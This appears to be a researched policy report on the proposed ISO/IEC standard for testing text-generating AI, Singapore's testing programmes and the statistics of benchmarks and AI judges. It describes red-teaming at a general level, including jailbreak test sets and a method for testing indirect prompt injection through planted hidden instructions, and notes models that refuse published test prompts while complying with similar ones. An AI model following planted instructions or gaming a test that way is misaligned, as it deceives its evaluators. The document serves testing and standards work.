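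A hospital testing a program that summarises patients' notes could use 23282 to measure how accurate the summaries are. Part 8 would be more useful for checking whether a cleverly worded request could make the program reveal another patient's diagnosis. This division is sensible, but the scope of Part 8 doesn't require it. Accuracy is also part of quality, so both documents could end up with instructions for measuring it, and a tester might not be able to follow both.

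The committee has three ways to prevent this. First, the drafters are to coordinate with the group writing 23282, Joint Working Group 5, which SC 42 shares with ISO's committee on language and terminology. Second, a subgroup of Joint Working Group 5 is to help develop material on language systems that concerns more than one project. Third, Part 8 is to refer to 23282 for what it already covers and concentrate on the gaps.

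The third method would do most to prevent contradictions, because a cross-reference leaves only one set of instructions. It would also make Part 8 depend on 23282, which is much further along but could still change. Finland's standards body took comments on the enquiry draft, ISO/IEC (2026), until 4 November 2026. If those comments lead to major changes, the drafters of Part 8 will have to check every reference. Users may also have to buy two documents to carry out one test.

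Part 8 overlaps with 42119-7 in a different way. Part 7 gives "technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming for all types of AI system. It covers how to identify risks and methods of attack, plan and carry out an assessment, and report the findings. Part 8 would apply red teaming to one type of system. In principle, Part 7 could contain the general process, and Part 8 could add only what is specific to text, such as how to judge thousands of differently worded replies.

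The public documents give little detail on how this overlap will be managed. The scope says only that Part 8 "builds on" Part 7, and the justification discusses 23282 at length but doesn't mention Part 7. However, Joint Working Group 2 is drafting Part 8 and, according to DIN's record of the Part 7 project, is also responsible for Part 7. Some of the same experts can therefore work on both texts and notice duplication early.

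Timing may be a bigger problem. The latest public records show Part 7 and Part 8, which builds on it, both at the preparatory stage, so a late change to the process in Part 7 could force changes in Part 8. The two parts also differ in strength, since the scope of Part 7 includes only guidance and recommendations, whereas that of Part 8 includes requirements. If Part 8 turned some of Part 7's advice into requirements, a tester of chatbots would face stricter rules than a tester of medical imaging systems, for example.

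### The claims to be first

IMDA and EnterpriseSG called Part 8 "the first international standard of its kind" for testing generative AI. Taken literally, this is premature, since the document is unfinished and will be a Technical Specification rather than an International Standard. Part 8 could still fairly be called the first project of its kind, depending on how narrowly one defines "kind".

The strongest rival is 25590, which is specific to generative AI and covers measuring outputs, a large part of testing. ISO/IEC's project record, *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, shows that voting on the proposal began on 11 November 2024, four months before voting on Part 8. But the published scope of 25590 covers only the quality of output data and doesn't mention red teaming or any other way of running a test.

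Part 7 and 23282 are weaker candidates for the first standard of this kind. Both projects are older than Part 8 and cover chatbots, but neither is specifically about generative AI.

Part 8 therefore appears to be the first ISO/IEC project devoted to testing text-to-text generative AI systems. This is a narrower claim than most readers would take from the press release, and it does not cover other organisations that publish what they call international standards.

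China made a similar claim in November 2026. In *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described a China-led project as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Citing a press conference held by China's market regulator, Xinhua reported that China had prepared the document with several other countries in response to shared risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

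The Chinese title in the report matches that of 25568. SAC proposed that standard on a form dated 8 April 2024 and nominated as project leader Qing An of Alibaba, who later spoke at the AI Assurance Exchange in Singapore. Voting began on 30 October 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. That was more than four months before voting on Part 8, but only 12 days before voting on 25590.

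The two governments' claims don't conflict, because 25568 is about managing risks and Part 8 is about testing. Deepfakes and poisoning, the two risks in the Xinhua report, are outside the proposed scope of Part 8. China's claim is also worded more carefully, since it refers to a proposal rather than a standard.

China's claim to the first proposal on generative AI governance also depends on a narrow definition. ISO and IEC were already working on generative AI when SAC filled in its form, which takes its definition of generative AI from a draft amendment to the ISO and IEC AI vocabulary. That amendment is about terminology, so China can still claim the first proposal on governance if "governance" means guidance on managing risks. As with Part 8, the publicity came long after the proposal, with the Xinhua report appearing more than two and a half years after the date on SAC's form.

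## What testing experience did Singapore bring to the proposal?

In their April 2026 press release, IMDA and EnterpriseSG wrote that Part 8 builds on Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, its Starter Kit for testing applications that use large language models (LLMs), and its Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Only the toolkit was public on 17 March 2025, when national bodies began voting on the proposal. IMDA released a draft of the Starter Kit about two weeks before the vote closed and opened the sandbox four weeks after it closed. Unless the proposal drew on unpublished drafts, neither the Starter Kit nor the sandbox can have shaped the text that members voted on, but the experts now writing Part 8 can use both.

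### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

AI Verify consists of a checklist and software tests. Companies use the checklist to review how they manage AI against 11 principles, such as transparency and fairness. The software, known as the toolkit, dates from 2023, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The toolkit tests "traditional AI", such as a model that decides who gets a loan, for fairness, explainability and robustness. A bank could use it to find out whether the model approves men and women at similar rates, but not whether a chatbot's answer about loans is true.

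IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation has also matched it to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on how organisations manage AI. In the foundation's *Resource Library*, SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, praises this as a practical way to advance "global harmonisation". The work probably helped Singapore's standing in the committee, but it offers few methods for testing text.

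Project Moonshot, an open-source tool from 2024, is much closer to the subject of Part 8. It runs benchmarks and red-teaming on language models and the applications built on them. To run a benchmark, a user connects an application, picks a "cookbook" of tests for one type of risk and chooses how many prompts to run. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that Moonshot then produces a grade from A to E and a file of every prompt, response and evaluation. Because users choose the number of prompts, two applications with an A may have had very different amounts of testing.

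The tests come from several countries. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists 276 questions on facts about Singapore and 59 prompts on culturally or legally sensitive matters there, alongside American and international collections. In early 2026 this documentation covered four risks but not bias, which IMDA had already added to the Starter Kit. Two of the four cookbooks used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge the answers.

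Singapore had also done some red teaming before the vote. In November and December 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with partner institutes from nine Asian countries. Specialists in culture and language probed models for stereotypes in their own languages. They found bias in responses to everyday requests as well as to deliberate attacks, and gender bias was the most common kind.

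### One test from start to finish

IMDA arranged for Resaro, a testing company, to test Singapore Airlines' search assistant. The test was part of IMDA's Gen AI Sandbox, which is separate from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the method in unusual detail. It is undated but cites a 2025 report.

The assistant answers travel questions on the airline's public website. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. This assistant searches only the airline's own curated databases.

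To choose what to test, the team considered inaccuracy, offensive output, bias, privacy violations and attacks, along with the safeguards already in place. For example, the airline's software puts safety instructions before and after each customer's question. The team concluded, as the airline's own risk review had, that inaccurate or incomplete answers remained the main concern. The test therefore focused on accuracy, and Resaro left out deliberate attacks.

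Resaro and the airline put together 2,800 questions. About a third were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered to include misspellings or synonyms that a real customer might use. Resaro used a language model to generate the rest, along with their reference answers. This made it easy to cover more topics, but a mistake in a reference answer could make a correct reply look wrong.

To score a reply, one language model split it and the reference answer into separate claims, and another acted as judge and compared them. Suppose the reference answer says that travellers need a visa, a passport valid for six months, a return ticket and a vaccination certificate. The assistant gets the visa and passport right but adds that travellers need two photographs. Resaro's three measures would then be:

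- **Precision**, the share of the assistant's claims that the reference answer supports: 2 out of 3, or 67%.
- **Recall**, the share of the reference claims that the assistant included: 2 out of 4, or 50%.
- **F1**, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): 57%.

These scores show that something is wrong but not where, so Resaro also checked whether the software had found all the necessary documents or any irrelevant ones, and whether the documents supported the final answer. If the software never found the page about return tickets, the airline should improve the search. If it found the page but the model didn't use it, the fault is in the writing step. Resaro ran all these tests on both ordinary and altered questions to see whether spelling mistakes made the assistant less accurate.

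Resaro published no scores. Its account mentions a recall of 0.95 only to explain what such a number would mean. Readers can copy the method, but they can't tell how accurate the assistant was or how much the test improved it.

Resaro acknowledged several weaknesses in the method. The scores didn't measure clarity, and every claim had equal weight, so leaving out a visa requirement lowered the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. Resaro also suggested asking each question several times in future tests. The account omits how often the judge agreed with a human expert, which a reader would need to know before trusting the scores.

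### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot to find out how specialists test complete applications rather than the models underneath. By May they had matched 17 organisations that had built or used generative AI with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the others came from eight places, including Canada, France, Taiwan and the US. The pilot required that an outside firm do the testing and that the application be in use or intended for use.

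Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in limited release and one was still in testing, according to the pilot report by the AI Verify Foundation. Twelve were for staff and five for the public. They included a coding assistant at the technology company NCS, a tool that drafts emails to Standard Chartered's wealthy clients, and Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers. A person was involved in the normal workflow of 12 of the applications, which gave some protection against mistakes.

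Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete output, chosen for 15 applications, followed by breaches of industry or company rules and unsafe content, chosen for nine each. Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. Testers didn't have time to cover every risk the organisations considered a priority.

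The firms got their test inputs in four ways, and many used more than one.

| Source of test inputs | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual but harmless use | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of airport customer and generated questions for each |
| Data made for the application | 9 | Softserve used past patient records at Changi General Hospital |
| Red teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential information |
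| Standard benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety tests on two applications |

Benchmarking looks unpopular in this table partly because the foundation uses the word only for standardised tests. Test data made for one application can also be a fixed list with set criteria, which counts as benchmarking in the wider sense. The firms objected to ready-made questions. A public benchmark can't show whether a bank's chatbot follows the bank's own policies, because its questions aren't based on them.

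Language models and human reviewers were the most common evaluators. According to the report's text, models judged 14 applications and people judged 13, but its table reverses these numbers. Most firms used both because people were too slow to read everything and the models needed checking. About half also used fixed rules, mainly for applications that extracted facts from documents.

The test at Changi General Hospital shows why some firms also tested steps inside the application. The hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. An overall score for the summary could hide a serious error, such as the wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report. Softserve therefore compared the extracted facts with a correct list, and separately checked which follow-up those facts required under the medical guideline. Both checks used ordinary code instead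 of a language model to evaluate the results.

Getting suitable test data was the biggest difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Historical records were scarce, and some needed new labels from experts or had personal details that had to be removed. One solution was to expand a small set of good examples. For example, Fourtitude wrote 68 questions based on its experience in the region, and AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts.

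Slow or limited access to the application caused trouble in five cases, as did confidentiality. In four, testers couldn't see enough of the application's internal steps, and in another four they struggled to get time with experts. Most firms ran only a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

The proposed standard is meant to make tests reproducible. Only three cases listed repeatability as a problem, but firms with so little time may not have repeated many tests. The pilot also did not compare testers. Changi Airport had two testers, but Guardrails AI simulated ordinary customers while PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot, so their results were not meant to match.

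The pilot's participants asked for standards on what to test and how, with the goal "same system, two testers = same outcome". Some also wanted formal accreditation of testing firms. These requests support the Part 8 proposal's claim that industry wants standard methods, but the pilot doesn't show that such methods would lead different testers to the same outcome.

### From pilot to sandbox

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The sandbox extended the pilot's scope to AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions override an application's own (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*).

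In the sandbox, the foundation introduces organisations to testing firms, which then have up to three months to do the work. Despite its name, the sandbox doesn't provide a software environment for testing. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the Starter Kit is baseline guidance, but firms may depart from it and should explain which parts didn't apply. Participants receive no certificate or regulatory approval. IMDA and the foundation were also working on funding part of the testers' fees.

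By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group had 13. The foundation's sandbox page showed the same total in December 2026.

The new group was more varied. A Thai bank's technology company tested a staff chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two and Thai written in Roman letters. Other firms tested an emotional-support chatbot for children, a voice program for training medical students and accounting software that uses AI agents. The last two involve more than text input and output, so they are less useful as preparation for Part 8.

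Fourtitude returned with a different tester, Dynamo AI, to examine how its chatbot handled religion, race, politics and royalty. It learned that a company can't "copy-paste" safeguards from one setting to another, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025). The same is probably true of tests, which would make them harder to standardise in detail.

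### How much can 30 cases prove?

All the participants volunteered. A company that suspects its chatbot is unsafe has little reason to invite an outside tester and agree to a published case study, so the sample probably leaves out some of the worst applications. The sandbox also favours novelty, because each application has to add to what IMDA and the foundation already know. That is a sensible way to learn about new problems, but it means the 30 cases can't show how common a problem is.

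The results are also confidential. IMDA and the foundation didn't ask for them during the pilot, and in the sandbox they receive results only by special agreement. Confidentiality probably persuaded more companies to take part, but it also means that nobody can use the programme's public reports to check whether a test found serious faults, whether the company fixed them, or whether tested applications later caused less harm than untested ones.

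Almost everything known about the programme comes from IMDA, its subsidiary and the firms involved. IMDA wants to show that its approach works, and the testing firms want customers. The reports are more believable because they describe the difficulties openly, though reporting those difficulties also benefits firms that sell expert help. An independent evaluation with access to the results would be much stronger evidence.

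The programme is still useful for drafting a standard. A working group needs to know what testers can do in a few weeks and what information they can't get, and 30 real projects are a reasonable source for that. The projects do not prove that the methods make AI safer.

### The Starter Kit, step by step

IMDA put the lessons into the Starter Kit, its most detailed guidance on testing text applications. A four-week consultation on the draft ended on 25 June 2025, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's article *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. More than 60 companies gave feedback, and version 1.0 followed in January 2026. The kit is voluntary and mainly covers testing before an application is deployed. A separate kit for agents came out in October 2026.

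**Step 1: identify risks and set thresholds.** The kit covers five risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal material
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to override the application's safeguards

An organisation lists how people will use the application and then decides which risks matter. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot for hospital staff that summarises patients' histories and suggests how urgently they need care. Inaccuracy matters for both tasks, and bias matters for the second because the chatbot might systematically recommend less care for some groups. Data leakage may matter less because outsiders can't use the chatbot, though IMDA still advises a small test.

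Each organisation next sets its own thresholds, or pass marks. IMDA rejects a single baseline for all applications because a made-up detail may be harmless in a poem but could lead to injury in medical advice. IMDA suggests two kinds of threshold.

A "hard gate" applies where even rare failures are unacceptable. For illegal content, for example, the benchmark should produce no failures. A comparative threshold is for less clear-cut cases, where the organisation might require the application to do at least as well as the staff who did the job before, a competing product, the previous version or the underlying model. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default of 95% safe responses across 1,600 prompts, but even one dangerous failure calls for investigation.

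A company could cheat by choosing a pass mark it knows it will reach. To discourage this, IMDA says companies should set thresholds before testing and record the evidence for any later change. This makes cheating harder, but the kit is voluntary, so nobody is required to check whether companies do this.

There is no fixed rule on how much to test, but IMDA recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the stakes are higher. An organisation short of money can run every prompt once and repeat only those with borderline results. These numbers are enough to find common faults, but a system that passes all 200 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

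The kit also repeats a mistake from the pilot report. Both give roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. If the replies are independent, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The corrected figure strengthens IMDA's point that testers can't find very rare failures simply by running many prompts, but a company that relied on the original figure would be far too confident.

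In the second step, the tester looks only at the application's answers before testing its components. Accuracy tests include questions that the application should decline. For example, a shop's chatbot should answer questions about the returns policy but decline to argue about parenting. To test for bias, the tester can compare outcomes between groups, or change one detail, such as an applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. Tests for harmful content and data leakage also check for excessive caution, because a chatbot could avoid leaking data by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

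The tester then examines the parts, such as the input and output filters, the standing instructions and the document search. The tester can test a part alone, or remove it and see what changes. IMDA recommends examining the parts mainly when the output tests go badly, but a part can be faulty even when the answer is right. The shop's chatbot might find the wrong policy in its search but still give the right deadline from the model's memory, and then give the wrong one when the policy changes.

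**The third step is to assess the results.** Passing the threshold isn't enough, because an application that is right 99% of the time could be dangerous in the other 1%. IMDA advises breaking down scores by topic or type of attack, comparing repeated runs, and reading the failures, because sometimes the application was right and the model judging it was wrong. The organisation then decides whether to release the application or fix it and test again. It should also repeat tests after significant changes and at regular intervals.

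### Comparing the kit with the proposal

The claim that Part 8 builds on the Starter Kit comes from the press release. The proposal, as published by BSI, mentions Moonshot but not the kit. In the kit, IMDA describes its work as a step towards "codifying standards for AI testing and assurance", and the kit's list of related international frameworks includes ISO/IEC 42001 but not Part 8. Most of the connection has to be inferred from similarities between the kit and the proposal.

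| Point | Starter Kit, version 1.0 | Proposal for Part 8 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Moonshot for running the tests | Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as examples | Documented |
| Systems | Applications that generate text | Text-to-text systems | Inferred |
| Methods | Benchmarking and red teaming, used together | The same | Inferred; the proposal credits AI safety institutes |
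| Risks | Five, listed above | Hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and data disclosure | Inferred |
| Amount of testing | Suggested numbers of prompts | No minimum number | None; they differ |
| Pass marks | Each organisation sets its own | Not mentioned | None |
| Components | Tested after outputs | Not mentioned | None |
| Interpreting results | One of the three steps | In the scope | Inferred |
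| Force | Voluntary guidance | Requirements and guidance | None; they differ |

The similarities don't prove that the kit came first. The 2025 draft kit covered four risks but left out bias, which was already in the proposal. IMDA may have taken ideas for the kit from the standards work, or the same people may have worked on both. Two groups could also have arrived at such a common list of risks separately.

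The proposal also defines red teaming more narrowly than IMDA does. It covers only adversarial testing, while IMDA includes harmless probing, such as confusing questions from an ordinary customer. The pilot report calls this harmless probing simulation, and it was the most common source of test inputs in the pilot. If Part 8 keeps the narrower definition, the drafters will need to cover simulation elsewhere.

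The proposal leaves open whether "prompt-based attacks" include instructions hidden in an email or web page, which is called indirect prompt injection. In the kit, IMDA suggests testing for this by planting a document with hidden instructions, making an innocent request that leads the application to read it, and checking whether the application follows the instructions. IMDA treats such tests as part of wider cybersecurity work, so the drafters could reasonably include or exclude them.

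The sandbox may be more useful than the kit on documentation. The kit has no chapter on writing test reports. The sandbox asks participants to publish the application's design, the risks considered, the test method, the tools, the measures and evaluators, how they decided what counted as a good result, and the effort involved. That list would be a good start for Part 8's documentation clauses if the number of prompts and the actual results were added.

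## How is a generative AI system benchmarked, and when can two results be compared?

A published AI benchmark usually comes with test questions and a way of scoring the answers. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of the quality of AI benchmarks, includes both in its definition of a benchmark. A tester who downloads a benchmark still has to decide how to put the questions to the system, which settings to use, who or what judges the answers, and what score is good enough. Two testers who make different choices can get different results from the same benchmark on the same chatbot.

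### Testing together in ten languages

Government AI institutes have been developing common methods by testing the same systems together. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members include Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK, the US and the European Union.

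*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and a larger group tested models in several languages in February 2025. The third exercise tested AI agents, and the network published its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The proposal for Part 8, published by BSI, cites the first two exercises as examples of institutes combining several kinds of test.

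The multilingual exercise is the closest to what Part 8 would cover. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests led by Singapore's institute of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili. The English test set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to make the model break its own rules (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts or checked machine translations, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, and a third model judged the replies. Staff at the institutes then judged the replies in the languages they knew, and their verdicts overrode the model's.

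Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the share of acceptable replies was within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five areas. Vij and colleagues call these findings indicative, because the figures for each language came from a single run and few people cross-checked the human judgements. Both models are also now out of date, so the exercise is more useful as a record of what goes wrong in testing than as a measure of the models' safeguards.

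The ten-language exercise only partly showed whether different testers get the same result. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups, while Singapore alone ran the other eight languages. Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in all three exercises: the institutes that led each one also ran the models. In the exercise on agents, for example, Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of them running a model. The network has not yet published a trial in which every institute runs the whole test separately, which would be the best evidence that its methods are reproducible.

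### What to measure and what to ask

A benchmark run starts with the property to be measured, called the construct. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's guidance for independent testers, asks for a precise definition in advance, including what the definition leaves out. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its chatbot gives unsafe answers. One tester might count only replies that reveal personal data or help someone commit a crime. Another who also counts insults and bad medical advice will find more unsafe answers in the same replies. In the multilingual exercise, a reply was acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, so the scores can't be compared with those from a test of safety alone.

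The tester then needs a test set. A set of polite questions about returns will produce fewer unsafe answers than one full of attempts to get the staff discount code. Difficulty is hard to match even when two sets cover the same subjects. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Two testers therefore can't rely on expert ratings alone to make their sets equally hard.

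Translation can also change a test. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations were inadequate. Some prompts kept their English names, and the mix of languages made them less effective as safety tests. Rewriting each prompt for the local culture would solve that problem, but the new prompts might no longer be equivalent to the English ones.

A benchmark's answer key may also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Because of these errors, an agent that confidently solved a task could lose marks and appear overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks whose grading they had verified, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

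### Putting the questions to the system

The same prompts can be given to a system in different ways. A chatbot normally receives its standing instructions separately from the user's message, which helps it tell them apart. For the jailbreaking prompts in the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute put both into a single message. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that this made it less clear which instructions should take priority. A tester who used the same 251 prompts but kept the two parts separate might well get different results.

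Results also depend on the settings used. "Temperature" controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and many newer models also let the tester choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. NAAIMES warns that replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests together. Two providers may also run the same model with different input length limits, or one may store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A report that names only the model therefore omits information that could explain why its results differ from another's.

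Whether testers should all use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A shop choosing between two finished chatbots should test each one exactly as customers would use it. A government checking whether a model could help a criminal needs to see the model at its most capable, and the prompt wording that achieves this may differ between models. NAAIMES accepts such differences in how testers obtain the answers, but says that the scoring criteria and evaluators should always be comparable.

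A tester who keeps rewording prompts until the score improves may have found wording that suits only those questions. NAAIMES recommends experimenting on one part of the test set and reporting results only from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test.

This protection can make the result less precise. If the tester has 400 prompts and saves 100, the margin of error around a 5% failure rate grows from about 2 percentage points to about 4. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and having enough questions in each part matters more than the exact split. The shop's tester may not need to adjust anything, since the chatbot's instructions and settings are already fixed.

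### Judging the answers and setting a pass mark

Evaluators can disagree about how to classify a reply. In several languages, including Malay and Cantonese, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. An evaluator that gives too much weight to the warning will record the reply as safe. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided direct refusals, which can seem impolite, so a rule that looks for "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals.

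The choice of metric can change the result even when the evaluators agree. The institutes added a "not applicable" category during the exercise for replies that didn't fit the others. Suppose 40 of a chatbot's 400 replies are gibberish and 20 are unsafe. The unsafe rate is 5% if the gibberish is included and 5.6% if it is excluded.

Results can differ even more when testers ask each question several times. Suppose every reply has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, and a tester asks each question five times. The tester will report a failure rate of about 5% by averaging all the replies, but about 23% by counting a question as failed if any of its five replies is unsafe. The average is a better guide to what ordinary customers will see, while the stricter count is more relevant to someone who keeps trying to get an unsafe reply.

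The threshold determines whether a score passes or fails. With a limit of 6% unsafe answers, a chatbot passes at 5% and fails at 8%. If its true rate is close to the limit, the outcome depends largely on chance. A more cautious rule requires the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of plausible true rates) to be below the limit. With 20 unsafe answers out of 400, the upper end is about 7.6%, so the chatbot would fail under this rule despite scoring 5%.

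### Are 5% and 8% really different?

Suppose two testers, A and B, each pick 400 prompts at random from the same large pool and give them to the shop's chatbot. A finds 20 unsafe answers (5%) and B finds 32 (8%). B's rate is 60% higher than A's, which looks like a serious disagreement.

To find out whether chance could explain it, calculate the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if both testers started again with new prompts:

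√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The observed difference is 3 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. The interval includes zero, so both testers could be measuring the same failure rate, but it also includes a gap of 6 points, so the results don't prove that the two tests are equivalent. Each tester would need about 1,060 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 5% and 8%. NAAIMES recommends this kind of calculation, known as power analysis, for choosing the size of a test.

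ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI Safety Institute, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers might be no better, according to the guide, because the two intervals overlap. Overlap is a useful warning, but two intervals can also overlap when the difference is real, so it is safer to calculate the difference directly. If B had found 36 unsafe answers, for example, the two intervals would still overlap, but the interval for the difference would be about 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero.

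The answer also changes if both testers used the same 400 prompts. Suppose 18 prompts produced unsafe answers for both testers, 2 only for A and 14 only for B, so the totals are still 20 and 32. If the two procedures were equivalent, the 16 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 2 to 14 would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The testers would then have good reason to look for a difference in their settings or evaluators. The percentages alone don't show this pattern, which is a strong argument for publishing the result for each prompt.

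Repeating a benchmark's questions reduces the error from variation in a system's replies, but not the error from the choice of questions. NIST distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Asking the same 400 questions five times gives a better estimate of accuracy on those 400. The estimate of accuracy on all similar questions still depends on which 400 were chosen, so it is less precise than an estimate from 2,000 different questions asked once each.

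Asking the same question repeatedly can still reveal what kind of problem a system has. The models that NIST studied averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task about tables of data, the models answered each question more consistently, and more of the variation was between questions. On the task about logical arguments, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Sending difficult subjects to the shop's staff would help only with consistent failures.

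Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. In a study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, they ran each task five times and found that the same agent often got different results on the same task. They describe their findings as preliminary. A chatbot that writes one reply may vary less than an agent, which takes many steps that can each go differently. A short trial with repeated prompts would show whether repeated runs are worth the extra cost.

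### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator is always right. Two figures describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it correctly passes. If *p* is the true rate of unsafe answers, then on average:

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

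An AI judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 would overstate a true unsafe-answer rate of 5%. The observed rate would be 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0735, or about 7.4%. In a test of 400 prompts with 20 unsafe answers, the judge would catch 18 and miss 2. It would also wrongly flag about 11 of the 380 safe answers, so it would flag about 29 in total. If Tester A had used faultless human reviewers and Tester B had used this judge, the judge's errors alone could explain most of the gap between their counts of 20 and 32.

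False alarms matter especially when failures are rare, because most answers are safe and any of them could be misjudged. This judge would report a failure rate of about 3% for a chatbot that never gave an unsafe answer, so it couldn't be used alone to check whether a system met a 1% limit.

A reader who knows both figures can reverse the calculation:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

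An observed rate of 8% then becomes about 5.7%. But the correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates were measured. Suppose people reviewed 100 safe answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged three. The judge's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The corrected rate would be 7.9% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and zero if it were 8%. Checking the judge on so few answers can leave more uncertainty than the choice of prompts did.

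Vij and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the human reviewer with a discrepancy rate, the share of replies on which the two disagreed. This rate is easy to understand, but it combines missed failures with false alarms, which readers need to see separately. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a judge that passes everything will still agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time.

Comparing two systems is less risky if the same judge assesses both. If the true rates were 5% and 8%, the judge in the example would report about 7.4% and 10%. Both figures are too high, but the order is right. This works only if the judge has the same error rates for both systems. In the multilingual exercise, the institutes chose a different model from the two under test as the judge, to avoid bias towards models of the same family.

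Human reviewers aren't a perfect reference either, since some in the multilingual exercise changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Vij and colleagues concluded that an AI judge was promising as a first evaluator but that people were still needed, especially for replies that mixed safe and harmful content. A practical compromise is for people to read every answer the judge flags, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of those it passes, to look for problems it missed.

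### Questions that leak into training data

The internet text in a model's training data may include published test questions and their answers. A model trained on them can score highly without being equally good at new questions. It might also learn to refuse the published requests in a safety test but still comply with similar ones.

ISED suggests keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the published and private parts. If a model got 95% on the published part and 80% on the private part, leakage would be a likely explanation, provided that both parts were equally hard. Some benchmark files also include a distinctive string of characters, called a canary, to help detect leaks. However, a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED argues that testers must withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially. How much to withhold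 is still under debate.

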